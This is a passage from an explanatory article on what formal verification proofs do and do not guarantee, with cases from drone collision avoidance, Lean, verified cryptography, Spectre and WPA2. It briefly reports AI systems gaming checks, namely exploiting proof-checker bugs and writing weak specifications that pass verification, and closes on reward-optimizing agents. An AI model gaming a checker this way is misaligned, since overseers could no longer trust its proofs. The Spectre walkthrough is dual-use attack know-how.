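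In a more worrying run, the drone is flying at 114 feet per second and an intruder is approaching from behind at 1,100. On these figures, the intruder would pass more than 4,000 feet away if the drone flew straight. Instead, the system orders a long right turn that takes the drone back into the intruder's path, and about a minute after the start they are 254 feet apart. Bak and Tran note that designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near collisions in simulation. A system could do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

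### Safe at some speeds

Since many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the speeds and tried again. The verdict depended heavily on the operating conditions, the range of circumstances that the check covers:

| Drone's speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Collisions in the original system |
| 950 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,200 | A collision in the original system, with the drone at 964 |
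| 1,000 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | Rounded system proved safe |
| Exactly 200 | Exactly 185 | Rounded system proved safe |

The proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise, so this guarantee would be of little use for most drones. Limiting the intruder's speed instead didn't work as well, because the search still found a collision with an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second, after a run of 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the system switched from a left turn to a right turn, just as the intruder crossed directly behind the drone and the value of its bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

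Both safety proofs apply to the rounded system, and the original networks may still behave differently between grid points. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the aircraft, which might slightly reduce performance. The aircraft would then run the same controller that the proof describes, as premise 3 requires.

The analysis also makes several idealized assumptions:

- Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder never turns.
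- The sensors have no errors.
- The drone carries out each advisory exactly and without delay.
- Only the positions at one-second intervals count as collisions.

These assumptions make the counterexamples stronger evidence against the system, because a system that causes collisions even with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder has a fault of its own. They also make the safety proofs weaker, since a proof about intruders that fly straight doesn't cover one that turns. The one-second interval matters too, because two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,100 feet per second each close the distance by 2,200 feet between checks, so they could pass through the whole 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

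The networks came from an early prototype, so none of this shows that an aircraft in service has these faults.

### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also compared their search with the usual alternative of simulating many random encounters. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with their relative altitude changing. The same-altitude batches contained an average of 17 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 encounters. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million encounters, so most batches contained none.

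Simulation also mostly found the same kind of collision. In the same-altitude cases, the average speeds were 133 feet per second for the drone and 998 for the intruder. Someone relying on these results might reasonably have concluded that faster drones were safe:

| | Fastest drone in a collision found by simulation (ft/s) | Fastest drone in a collision found by the backward search (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|
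| Same altitude | 452 | 882 |
| Changing altitude | 343 | 964 |

Simulation is still useful because it can include sensor noise and turning intruders, which the backward search left out, and can estimate how often collisions happen. An earlier study simulated the networks with noise and put the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000, but it couldn't show whether the noise or the controller caused the near collisions.

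### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Bak and Tran's method depends on few inputs and simple equations of motion. Most tools for checking neural-network controllers work forward from a set of starting states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one family of these tools, explains that computing the exact set of reachable states is generally intractable when a neural network controls a system with nonlinear motion. The tools therefore compute a larger set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. As with the abstractions described earlier, a proof that the larger set is safe also applies to the modelled system, but a violation may involve only states that the system can't reach.

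The extra room can grow quickly. Suppose a tool can only store upright boxes, and the true set of positions is a square that rotates by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide, and the tool must rotate that whole box at the next step. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that early methods often had large errors of this general kind. Newer tools reduce them by using shapes more flexible than boxes.

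An annual friendly competition gives a good idea of what these tools can do. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe five tools applied to 12 closed-loop problems. One of the tools, CORA, had these results among others:

| Problem | Time covered by the check | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car in front slows | 5 s | Verified | 3 s |
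| Stabilize a quadrotor with 12 continuous variables | 5 s | Verified | 30 s |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | Verified | 423 s |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, training for robustness | 6 s | Verified | 2 s |
| Keep a docking spacecraft within a speed limit | 40 s | No verdict | 100 s |

In the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA could neither prove nor refute safety because its set of possible states grew too fast. The two robot controllers do the same task, but the one trained on sets of uncertain states was about 200 times faster to verify. Designers can therefore make a controller much easier to verify by choosing how to train it.

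One of the problems is a simplified relative of ACAS X. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, a band only four feet wide, and the check covers ten seconds. The pilot has some choice about how hard to accelerate in response to an advisory. CORA checked one pilot who always chooses the middle value and another who always chooses the value that brings the aircraft closer together:

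| Aircraft's initial descent (ft/s) | Middle choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 | Safe | Near collision |
| 25.5 | Near collision | Near collision |
| 28.5 | Near collision | Near collision |

At 22.5 feet per second, the same networks are safe with one pilot and unsafe with the other, although both pilots comply with the advisories.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, which was of similar size, with four tools and 12 problems. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that scaling to large models and validation in the real world were persistent problems. Closed-loop proofs for learned controllers exist and can often be computed quickly, but the published ones mostly cover small networks,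 narrow ranges of starting states and a few seconds of motion.

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) also try to repair controllers that fail the check. Their controllers divide a continuous space into finitely many box-shaped cells and assign one action to each. The list of cells and actions is complete, but it doesn't show where the system will go, so verification still requires computing which boxes the closed loop can reach. If a further step adds no reachable boxes and none of those already found is unsafe, the controller is safe for all later times, by the same induction as for the gate.

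When the check fails, changing the last action before the crash may not help, because a car may already be going too fast to stop. The repair method, ReachECO, steps backward from the crash until it finds a point where different actions lead to safety. It then changes the actions in the relevant cells, leaves the other cells alone and runs the check again. It repaired controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and driving. Because the reachable boxes come from equations of motion, the new guarantee covers a car only if its brakes work at least as well as the equations assume.

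## Whether the checked model matches the running system

Premise 3 requires the list to describe the system that runs. This is not trivial even for a gate controller whose table has six rows, because the box beside the track contains a processor running machine instructions, which a compiler produced from a program that somebody wrote from the table. If any of these can do something that has no counterpart on the list, the search has not covered it.

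### Abstraction and refinement

The three-state garage counter described earlier is an abstraction of the real counter, because it leaves out detail but allows everything the real one can do. The real counter is in turn a refinement of the three-state model. To prove that a system refines a model, one gives a function f that assigns a model state to every state of the real system, and checks two conditions:

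1. If s is an initial state of the real system, f(s) is an initial state of the model.
2. If the real system can step from s to s′, then either the model can step from f(s) to f(s′), or f(s) = f(s′).

Condition 2 includes the second option because real systems take many small steps for each step of the model. A processor may execute hundreds of instructions to look up one row of the gate's table, and nearly all of them leave the model state unchanged.

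By induction, f maps every real run to a run of the model, possibly with some states repeated. Safety properties therefore carry over to the implementation, as long as they don't depend on the number of steps.

Liveness properties need an extra argument, because a real system that freezes satisfies both conditions. Properties about what remains possible don't carry over, as with the garage counter. Secrecy may not carry over either. Suppose a model allows a device to emit either 0 or 1 at every step, whatever secret bit it stores, so the outputs reveal nothing about the secret. A real device that always emits the secret bit takes only steps that the model allows, so it is a correct refinement, but its first output reveals the secret.

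A single hidden variable can break the correspondence. Suppose someone models the arm at the crossing as lowered whenever the controller is in DOWN, but the real motor needs two more steps after it receives the signal:

| Step | Train | Controller | Arm in the model | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Far | UP | raised | raised |
| 1 | Near | DOWN | lowered | raised |
| 2 | On | DOWN | lowered | halfway |
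| 3 | On | DOWN | lowered | lowered |

At step 2 the train is on the crossing and the arm is only halfway down. If f matches the real arm with the modelled one, condition 2 fails at step 1, because in the model the arm can't stay raised as the train reaches Near. Anyone who tried to prove the refinement would find the problem at that step.

If f ignores the arm and keeps only the train's position and the controller's memory, every real step has a counterpart and the proof succeeds. But it then proves only that a value in memory is DOWN while the train is On. How much a refinement proof establishes therefore depends on the choice of f. It is better to add the motor's position to the model. The search then finds the dangerous run, unless the model also requires every train to spend an extra step at Near. The railway could make that true by moving the *approach* sensor further up the line.

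### What a proof depends on

Refinements can be chained. If the machine code refines the program and the program refines the model, the machine code also refines the model. Each proof in the chain replaces an assumption, but some assumptions always remain. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) defines the trusted computing base as everything unverified that a system's correct operation relies on, and observes that every proof about a real-world artifact has one.

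Pancake is a programming language for device drivers, with a compiler proved correct in the theorem prover HOL4. That result depends on HOL4 being sound, on the Arm processor behaving as its official specification describes, and on an unverified linker, the program that joins the driver to other code. The driver's properties and the compiler's correctness are also proved separately, and no single theorem yet connects the two.

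Newer projects that use AI to write proofs have similar limits. *Pre-QED* (2026) takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that feed arbitrary inputs to a software library. It aims to prove that for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the harness terminates normally, with no memory errors or failed assertions. The result covers only the library calls that the harness makes, and it depends on the proof checker, the compiler that built the checker, the operating system and the hardware all working correctly.

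*SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software issues and prove their fixes correct. The proof covers a verified version of the fix, but the software runs a separate patch. The evidence that they match comes from running both, fuzzing and adversarial audits, and the paper states that the resulting claim "is not a proof". So even when premise 1 has been proved, premise 3 still depends on testing.

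### The Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA gave an AI system called the Remote Agent control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. The agent had a planner, a diagnosis system and an Executive, which carried out plans by running many tasks at once. The Executive stopped responding within 24 hours. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had model checked part of it two years earlier, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

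That part kept tasks from interfering with each other. For example, a task that needed the camera on would lock that condition in a table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A background program, the daemon, woke up whenever the table or the spacecraft's state changed, and interrupted any task whose locked condition no longer held.

In April and May 1997, the researchers turned about 3,000 lines of the Executive's code into a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN, with a limited number of tasks and conditions. The modelling took about 12 person-weeks. The models typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and a search took at most about 20 seconds.

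They checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it terminates. SPIN's counterexamples revealed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and the last merely ran some code twice. One of the errors was in the daemon:

1. The daemon checks the table and finds nothing wrong.
2. It compares two event counts to see whether anything has changed during the check. Nothing has.
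3. Before the daemon goes to sleep, a locked condition fails and a signal arrives.
4. The daemon has already made its comparison, so it goes to sleep and misses the signal.

The remedy is to put the comparison and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

The deadlock in flight followed the same pattern in another part of the Executive. One task missed a signal that arrived after its comparison but before it went to sleep. It and a second task then each waited for an event that only the other could produce. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never triggered the fault, because it needed very unlikely timing.

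Programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check ended. The group running the check was evaluating the technology and had neither the mission nor the resources to cover the whole Executive. Its model described only some of the code as it stood in 1997, so its list of states left out much of the system that flew. But the check had found this same kind of error, so the episode is a better argument for checking more code than for checking less.

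The damage was small. The experiment had already met 70% of its objectives, and the team completed the rest that Friday. The team also wrote a patch, but the mission decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

Havelund and colleagues then tested whether model checking could have found the fault. Over a weekend, without being told where the error was, one group picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code and another modelled them. The checker reported the deadlock by Sunday morning.

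Their quick model wasn't a sound abstraction, however. To keep it small, they made the event counter run 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. If three events arrive between two comparisons, the real counter has changed and the real task carries on, but the modelled counter is back at its old value and the modelled task goes to sleep, so the model has no step matching the real one. This did little harm when the aim was to find a bug, since people could compare the counterexample with the real code, but a search that found nothing would not have proved that the real code was free of the bug.

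The group was also developing a tool to avoid this problem. It replaces the counters with yes-or-no questions, such as whether two counts are equal, and allows both answers when either is possible. The resulting model includes every run of the real program, plus some that the program can't produce.

### Bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three have machine-checked proofs and keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

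The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, wrote test cases, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They also built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes, and made the operating system return false errors. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate.

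They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion in a client program was always true, so it tested nothing |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A server assumed that one read would return a whole message |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The interface, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified program to the operating system and the network. Verdi's server read requests from a network connection that can deliver a message in pieces. Its developers had not allowed for the state in which only part of a request had arrived, so when that happened, the server tried to decode the partial request and crashed.

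Another Verdi bug involved code generated from the verified program itself. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of stack memory. The function was correct in the mathematical model, which had no limit on the stack.

Bugs in the tools also undermined premise 1. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed when it started. The build tool did not detect the crash message, so it reported that the program had passed and then built it, even if the program asserted something false.

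Nine of the 11 interface bugs made servers crash or hang, though the interface parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months, while a sample of one year's bug reports for four unverified systems in practical use included 12. They warn against comparing the totals directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts they covered.

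They attribute this to redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, keeps it from being detected, while a mistake in the unverified interface can survive without a second one.

### Faults around machine-checked software in 2026

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. A Claude agent attacked a copy of the code with the proofs and documentation removed to hide that it was verified. About 106 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two faults in code the proofs didn't cover.

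The first bug was in the code that reads archive files, which no theorem covered. A 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes makes the program request that much memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but a 64-bit processor's arithmetic returns to 0 at 2^64. With n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is

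24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23,

which the processor stores as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. In ordinary mathematics 24 + n is always greater than n, but this isn't true of the numbers a processor uses. Lean (2026) released a fix on 14 April.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a mismatch within Lean between the logical definition of a function that cuts pieces out of text and the compiled code that runs the function quickly. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both could derive a contradiction, and from that anything else, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's list of the axioms used showed that the proof relied on compiled code,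 so a careful reader could have spotted the trick.

A more serious case had no such warning. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the proof listed no extra axioms and also passed Nanoda, an independently written checker. According to Lean (2026), Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but the forged proof also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda. Lean released a fix on 28 July.

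A second checker therefore protects well against accidental errors, but less well against someone who has studied both checkers. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs. A mathematician who is trying to be right is unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may well find it, so its proofs need a more reliable checker.

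Cryptographic software also has a division between code the proofs cover and code they don't. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two partly verified libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a false proof about how data is stored.

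*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives the view of Cryspen, which develops libcrux. In February, Bhargavan knew of no bugs in the library's verified code, and Kobeissi's count of four comes from a revision in June. In HACL\*, an older library, a compiler generates C and assembly code from 245,000 lines of verified source. The library also includes 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the connecting code.

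Verifying libcrux also involves translating its Rust source into the language of the prover F\*, using a tool called hax. The proofs are about the translated version. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) found places where the translation distorts the program's meaning. In those cases, a proof can be correct but describe a different program from the one that runs.

### States below the level of the list

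A list can be complete at one level of description and leave out states at a lower one. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that affect most modern processors. One version exploits code like this:

if i < length(A), then read B[512 × A[i]]

At the level of the program, nothing happens when i is too large. Someone could enumerate every state of the program and prove that it never reads beyond the end of table A. The attack works as follows:

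1. The attacker runs the code many times with acceptable values of i. The processor's branch predictor, which guesses the results of tests to save time, begins to guess that this test will succeed.
2. The attacker supplies a value of i that points beyond A to a secret byte s. Before the result of the test is known, the processor follows its guess, reads s, and then reads B[512 × s].
3. The test fails, so the processor discards both results and restores its registers. The program continues as if neither read had happened.
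4. The entry from B is still in the cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 places in B that s could have selected, and the fastest one reveals s.

At every stage, the registers and main memory hold the values that the program-level model predicts. But the cache and the branch predictor also carry information from one step to the next, and that information affects how long later steps take. If timing counts as part of the system's behavior, the contents of the cache and branch predictor are part of its state, and the program-level list of states is incomplete.

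Lower-level effects can break safety properties as well as secrecy. In some memory chips, accessing one row of cells rapidly enough can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A flipped bit could switch the level crossing's gate controller from DOWN to UP while a train is on the crossing, even though the controller's table doesn't allow that step.

One response is to model the system at a lower level. *Granite* (2026) verifies a processor design against a contract of about 700 lines, which describes what a fragment of the RISC-V instruction set computes and what information it leaks. The proof removes the processor's circuit design from the trusted base, but the models of the memory system and the outside world remain in it. The contract also remains unless someone connects it to a proof about the software.

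There are more levels below the circuit design. For example, attackers have extracted secret keys by measuring how much power a chip draws. At a higher level, Bhargavan notes that compilers sometimes take code written to run in the same time regardless of the secret and produce instructions whose timing depends on it.

### Smith, Fetzer and their critics

Philosophers and computer scientists argued in the 1980s about whether anyone can prove that a running program is correct. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, wrote for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. One of Smith's examples, which Ladkin, in *Limiting Program Verification*, also discusses, is the American early-warning system that mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack in 1960. In outline, Smith's argument is:

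1. A computer system acts on the world by means of a model of the world.
2. Every model leaves something out.
3. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and both depend on the model.
4. The proof therefore can't show that the system will act properly in the world.

The early-warning program could have matched its specification perfectly even if nobody had thought of the moon. Many people who work on verification accept this argument. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

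James Fetzer's 1988 article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* caused more anger because it denied that a proof could guarantee even what the computer itself would do. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a summary of the argument by three of its critics, Bevier, Young and a different Smith:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing a program's performance.
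2. This is possible for algorithms, which are abstract and can't be executed by a machine, but not for programs, which can.
3. Little can be gained, and much can be lost, by trying to guarantee the reliability of programs when no guarantees are possible.

Fetzer accepted the summary, on condition that the first step describes what supporters of verification believe.

Ten researchers, including Leveson, rejected that first step in a letter headed *Editorial Process Verification*. They wrote that Fetzer had set up a straw man and cited no published claim of absolute certainty, and they called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous." Fetzer replied that his target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

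The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that Barwise's version of this quotation had left out the phrase "in any given environment". Hoare had used it to qualify his statement about the consequences of executing a program, which makes the claim conditional, much like an assume-guarantee rule. Barwise answered that "environment" could mean a physical setting or a mathematical model of one, so the ambiguity remained. Still, at least some supporters of verification did hold the kind of view Fetzer attacked. In a note on a 1979 *Letter to the Editor* about an earlier attack on verification, Leslie Lamport recalls that "quite a few" supporters had a completely unrealistic view of it.

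Critics answered the second step in several ways. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, observes that a one-line proof can show that any real program satisfies a specification logically equivalent to "true". This refutes the claim that verification is always impossible, but only by using a specification that places no requirements on the program.

In a more substantial reply, Bevier and colleagues conceded that physical logic gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but argued that at this level the difference is too small to matter. They added that denying any useful relation between a physical gate and its mathematical function would mean denying that physical science is possible. This is a good defense of proofs that go down to the gates, but it doesn't help a proof that stops at the program, because the Spectre attack works even when every gate behaves as its model predicts.

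Barwise thought that both sides were confusing a model with the thing it models. A theorem about a program is a theorem about the model, and people need evidence to tell whether the computer fits that model, as they do elsewhere in applied mathematics. The evidence is often good, because people designed computers and understand them well. Two other commentators, Dobson and Randell, likewise held that a proof gives people reason to believe that a program will run correctly but doesn't make it run correctly. They also blamed supporters of verification for overselling it.

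Fetzer's third step looks weakest against this background. In reply to the letter, Fetzer stated it more mildly, saying that verification wasn't useless but that people shouldn't pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. In a later online post, Fetzer claimed to have always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. That is close to Barwise's position, though they still disagree about how much confidence a proof about a model deserves in practice. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest that a proof justifies a great deal of confidence in the code it covers but very little in the code next to it.

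A proof about a whole computer system needs a model of the computer, its surroundings and its users, including what the users believe about the program and what they want from it. Barwise wrote that modelling the computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling the surroundings and users.

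## Whether the checked property captures the harm

If the gate controller's list is complete, the model of the railway is accurate, and the box beside the track runs exactly the listed machine, then the search proves that the controller is never in UP while a train is On. Premise 4 is that this property rules out the harm, which at a level crossing is a train hitting somebody. But the property only concerns a train and a value in memory, and showing that road users are safe takes several more steps.

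### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the general form of these steps in their 1997 article *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. Zave summarizes its message by writing that when it comes to requirements, the environment is not the most important thing but "the only thing". In their scheme, engineers have to show that

D, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from D and S together. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes based on the article, gives short definitions of the three parts:

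- R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the environment. At the crossing, it is that no train ever hits a road user.
- D is domain knowledge, which describes the environment as it is without the controller or in spite of it. It includes facts about trains, sensors, motors and drivers.
- S is the specification, a condition that the controller can bring about directly. At the crossing, it is that the controller orders the gate down after *approach* and doesn't order it up again until *leave*.

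This is a narrower sense of "specification" than the usual one, because S can only cover events in which the controller takes part. That includes a train passing a sensor, which produces an input, but not a car driving onto the rails.

For the gate, the whole argument goes like this:

1. When a train nears the crossing, the sensor sends *approach*. (D)
2. The controller then orders the gate down and keeps it down until *leave*. (S)
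3. The gate closes before the train arrives and stays closed until the train has gone. (D)
4. Nobody is on the crossing while the gate is closed. (D)
5. Therefore the train hits nobody. (R)

The six-row table is evidence only for step 2. Zave and Jackson also separate statements of fact from statements of what people want. Step 4 is listed as a fact, but it may only be what the designer hopes drivers will do.

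### The trapped car

Suppose the crossing has an arm on each side of the tracks, and both arms follow the same signal. A car drives onto the crossing behind a line of stopped traffic:

| Step | Train | Controller | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Far | UP | stops on the tracks behind the queue |
| 1 | Near | DOWN | is between the lowered arms |
| 2 | On | DOWN | is still there |

The controller is in DOWN while the train is On, so the proved property holds. Olderog and Dierks's stronger property, that the gate is fully closed whenever a train is in the crossing, can also hold. But the closed gate adds to the danger because it keeps the car in the crossing.

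Rewriting the table wouldn't help, because the controller receives the same inputs whether or not the car is there. One solution is to add an input, perhaps from an obstacle detector that holds the railway signal at red until the crossing is clear. Another is to have the arms block only the lanes that lead onto the crossing, which leaves the way out open but lets impatient drivers weave around them. Either change requires new domain knowledge. For example, the detector protects the car only if it detects every car and trains can stop in time.

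### Four kinds of specification gap

A specification gap is the difference between what the specification demands and what people need from the system. It can have at least four causes, and each needs a different repair:

| Fault | Example at the crossing | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A missing property | No property covers cars already on the tracks | Add one |
| A property that is true for an empty reason | "If the detector finds a car, the signal is red", checked in a model without cars | Add cars to the model |
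| A property about the wrong quantity | The controller is in DOWN, but the arm is stuck in the raised position | Measure the arm |
| False domain knowledge | "Drivers always clear the tracks before the gate closes" | Watch the road, then change the design |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. The trapped car is a case of false domain knowledge if the designer wrote down the assumption about drivers, but a case of a missing property if nobody thought about cars at all. Writing the assumption down is better because other people can then challenge it. Even when a specification is implemented correctly and the deduction from it is valid, the conclusion can be false if the domain knowledge is false. This happened in the 1993 landing accident at Warsaw, where the braking logic relied on a false assumption about an aircraft's wheels on a wet runway.

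### What vacuity and coverage checks find

Logicians call a property vacuously true if it holds for an empty reason. Suppose an engineer adds the obstacle detector and checks

G (car → red)

where *car* means that the detector reports a car and *red* that the railway signal is red. If the model contains no cars, *car* is never true, so the formula holds whatever the signal does.

A program can detect this by replacing part of the formula with "false" and checking again, a simple method that Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi describe in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification*. Here the replacement gives G (car → false), which means the detector never reports a car. This formula also holds in the model, so the original result did not depend on the signal.

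Contradictory assumptions also produce empty proofs. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A function is meant to find a number in a list, and its specification guarantees a position strictly between two given positions. Other code calls it to find 47 between positions 0 and 1. No whole number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so assuming the guarantee holds creates a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Dafny therefore accepts a proof that the number found is 45, and by default it gives no warning.

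Coverage checks look for parts of a system that the specification doesn't constrain. In testing, a line of code counts as covered if some test runs it. Chockler and colleagues point out that this definition is no use in model checking, because the search visits every reachable state anyway. In one standard alternative, the checker changes an output in a single state and repeats the check. If the property still holds, then the property doesn't cover that output in that state.

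The one-train gate model has three reachable states. Swapping UP and DOWN in each of them, while leaving the train's movements alone, gives:

| Original state | Changed state | Does G ¬(UP ∧ On) still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| UP, Far | DOWN, Far | Yes |
| DOWN, Near | UP, Near | Yes |
| DOWN, On | UP, On | No |

The property covers only one state in three. A gate that stayed closed forever would pass, and so would one that closed at the last moment. Coverage rises to all three states if we add the properties that the gate is up when the train is Far and down when it is Near.

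Tomb and Joshi get similar information for programs without repeating the check. They label each statement and have the solver report which labels it used in the proof. In one example, the verifier only has to prove that a binary search (a fast way to find an item in a sorted list) never reads outside the list. The proof doesn't depend on the lines that return the answer, so a version that always returned "not found" would pass too.

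Specifications this weak are common when AI writes them. *Re:Form* (2025) analyzes 115 failures by a small language model trained to write verified Dafny programs. In 60 of them the specification was too weak, and many of these programs still passed verification. Another 51 had specifications that the verifier couldn't prove, and only four had trivial ones, so outright cheating was rare.

*DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. Anyone can confirm the weakness by verifying both programs and running them on that input. But a specification that allows only one output for each valid input can still be wrong. For example, "Sort the names from Z to A" is the wrong specification if the user wanted them from A to Z.

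All these checks compare a specification with a model or a program, so they can't reveal a harm that is missing from both. The gate's three properties now cover every state of the model, but the car is still trapped because the model contains no cars. The checks also don't test whether the domain knowledge is true. Chockler and colleagues write that the completeness of a specification depends entirely on the competence of its author. They add that the author is often the designer, so the designer has probably overlooked any behavior missing from the specification.

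### Key reinstallation in WPA2

Wi-Fi networks had a serious flaw of this kind for more than a decade. When a phone joins a network protected by the WPA2 standard, it exchanges four messages with the access point:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The phone sends a random number of its own. Both sides compute a session key from the two numbers and a secret they already share.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
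4. The phone acknowledges this and installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it.

In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side correctly confirms the other's identity.

After the handshake, the phone gives each packet a number. It combines that number with the key to produce a string of bits, the keystream, and adds the keystream to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. This is secure only if the phone never reuses a packet number with the same key.

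In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to make that happen. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third one again, and an attacker within radio range can block the fourth message deliberately. When the phone receives the third message again, it reinstalls the same key and resets its packet counter, so the next packets use the same keystream as earlier ones. With four-bit messages, the effect is:

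| | Message | Keystream | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinstallation | 0110 | 1011 | 1101 |
| After reinstallation | 0011 | 1011 | 1000 |

Adding the two encrypted strings cancels the keystream and leaves 0101, the sum of the two messages. An attacker who can guess that the first message was 0110 can then work out that the second was 0011. Nearly every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some form of the attack. Android 6.0 was among the worst affected because it replaced the key with zeros, which made its traffic easy to read.

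None of this contradicts the 2005 proof. The attack doesn't reveal the session key or let anyone impersonate either side in the handshake. The proof's model had no step for installing a key, so it couldn't rule out a phone installing the same key twice. The encryption method had its own security proof, which assumed that packet numbers never repeat under one key. Both proofs were correct, but the handshake proof didn't establish that assumption. It also addressed the secrecy of the key, which users care about only because they want their messages to stay private.

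Once people knew about the problem, they could specify it. In 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues built a formal model that includes key installation and packet counters, and proved that the patched protocol is secure in that model.

### Agents that optimize an incomplete objective

A specification gap matters more when a system searches for ways to exploit it. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests such agents in tiny worlds of at most ten cells by ten. The agent receives a visible reward, and a score hidden from the agent measures what the designers really want.

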